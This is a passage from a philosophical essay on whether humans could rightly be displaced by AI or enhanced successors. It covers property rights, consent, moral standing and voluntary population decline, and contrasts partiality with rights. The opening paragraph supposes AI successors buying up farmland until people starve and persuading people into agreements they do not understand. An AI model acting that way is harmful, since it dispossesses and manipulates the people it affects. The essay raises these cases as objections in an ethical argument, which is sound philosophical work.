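Property rights give less protection, because people can sell what they own. Successors could offer prices no farmer would refuse and buy up farmland until most people couldn't afford food. Nobody would have stolen anything, but people without land or savings would starve. To object to this, one has to believe that living people have a claim to enough to live on, not only a right to be left alone. Consent would also be in doubt if successors were clever enough to persuade people to agree to almost anything, because a signature would then be poor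 evidence that the signer had understood the terms.

The LessWrong essay leaves future humans to decide whether to entrust their future to an AI, but doesn't explain how they could decide together. A majority can't consent to the deaths of a minority. One generation also can't easily consent for the next, so an irrevocable decision to let successors govern would bind children who had no say in it. A last generation that chose to have no children would avoid this problem, because there would be nobody left to bind. It may therefore be harder to consent properly to living under successors for ever than to dying out.

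People might also have a complaint against successors that never harmed them. *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* is about humans with radically enhanced minds, who might have stronger claims to benefits and stronger protection against harm than the rest of us. It argues that ordinary humans would suffer from losing relative standing, and that no benefit to the enhanced would make up for this. The same worry applies to AI successors if moral standing rises with mental ability. Savulescu seems to accept that it does, since Grau quotes him as saying that, on this kind of view, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". If so, we might have to save a successor before a human in a fire. This complaint concerns the shared future, in which humans would live alongside successors for as long as humans lasted.

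One can answer that rights don't come in degrees above some threshold, so anyone who can reason and make plans has them in full. For example, we don't give professors priority in lifeboats. If this view is correct, successors could surpass us in everything without gaining any right to push us aside.

### When nobody forces anyone

Suppose every couple freely decided to have one child. Each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone violating anyone's rights. But suppose one per cent of people had three children per couple instead, and their descendants did the same. Generations would shrink to about 855 million people and then start to grow again. Respecting the rights of the living would therefore prevent a voluntary decline from ending humanity, as long as a few people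 wanted to continue the species and could afford to have children.

If everyone chose not to have children, this would violate nobody's rights. Children who never exist can't claim that anyone has denied them their rights. People now alive might be sorry that nobody would read their books or continue their research, but an author can't demand that strangers have children so that she will have readers. She could fairly ask her neighbours to pay for nurseries, to make it easier for people who want children to have them.

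This is why loyalty to living people differs from loyalty to the species. Suppose an asteroid is approaching. We can deflect it, but doing so will leave everyone infertile, or we can let it hit and save only ten thousand people in a shelter, who will have children. Someone loyal to living people would save the eight billion, while someone loyal above all to the species would have to consider the shelter, which most of us would find chilling. Loyalty to the species might also justify forcing people to have children, which loyalty to the people themselves would rule out.

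Much of ordinary partiality is toward particular individuals. A mother's love for her daughter doesn't give her a reason to have a second child. Similarly, caring about everyone now alive doesn't commit the teacher to wanting more people later. To want that out of partiality, she has to care about humanity as a group, as a Welsh speaker may want there to be Welsh speakers in two hundred years without knowing who they will be. Williams's comparison with the Basques fits this kind of loyalty well, but it also shows the limits of such loyalty. Someone who wants the Basque people to survive can teach his own children the language, but he can't forbid other Basques to marry Spaniards or move to Paris.

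The teacher can hold either position and still grant that a universe of successors would be better. Partiality lets her reject the fifth premise directly. She can believe that 1,000 great works would be better than 950 and still want the 950, because they come with her own people. As Pugh and colleagues say of proposals to alter human nature, someone who objects out of partiality doesn't have to claim that the change would make things worse.

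Rights don't contradict the fifth premise so directly, because it is about what to want rather than what to do. Someone could fight the alien fleet and still think it a pity that the Earth wasn't empty when the aliens needed it. To reject the premise by appealing to rights, the teacher has to add that nobody is obliged to wish for their own death or dispossession because others would make better use of their place. That seems right. If a surgeon could save five strangers by killing you for your organs, five lives might be better than one, but you wouldn't be obliged to hope that he succeeds.

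In a voluntary decline no surgeon is chasing anyone, so this reply does not apply and the teacher can appeal only to her partiality. That partiality gives her a good reason to hope that younger people will have children and to help them if they do, but no right to insist that they have them.
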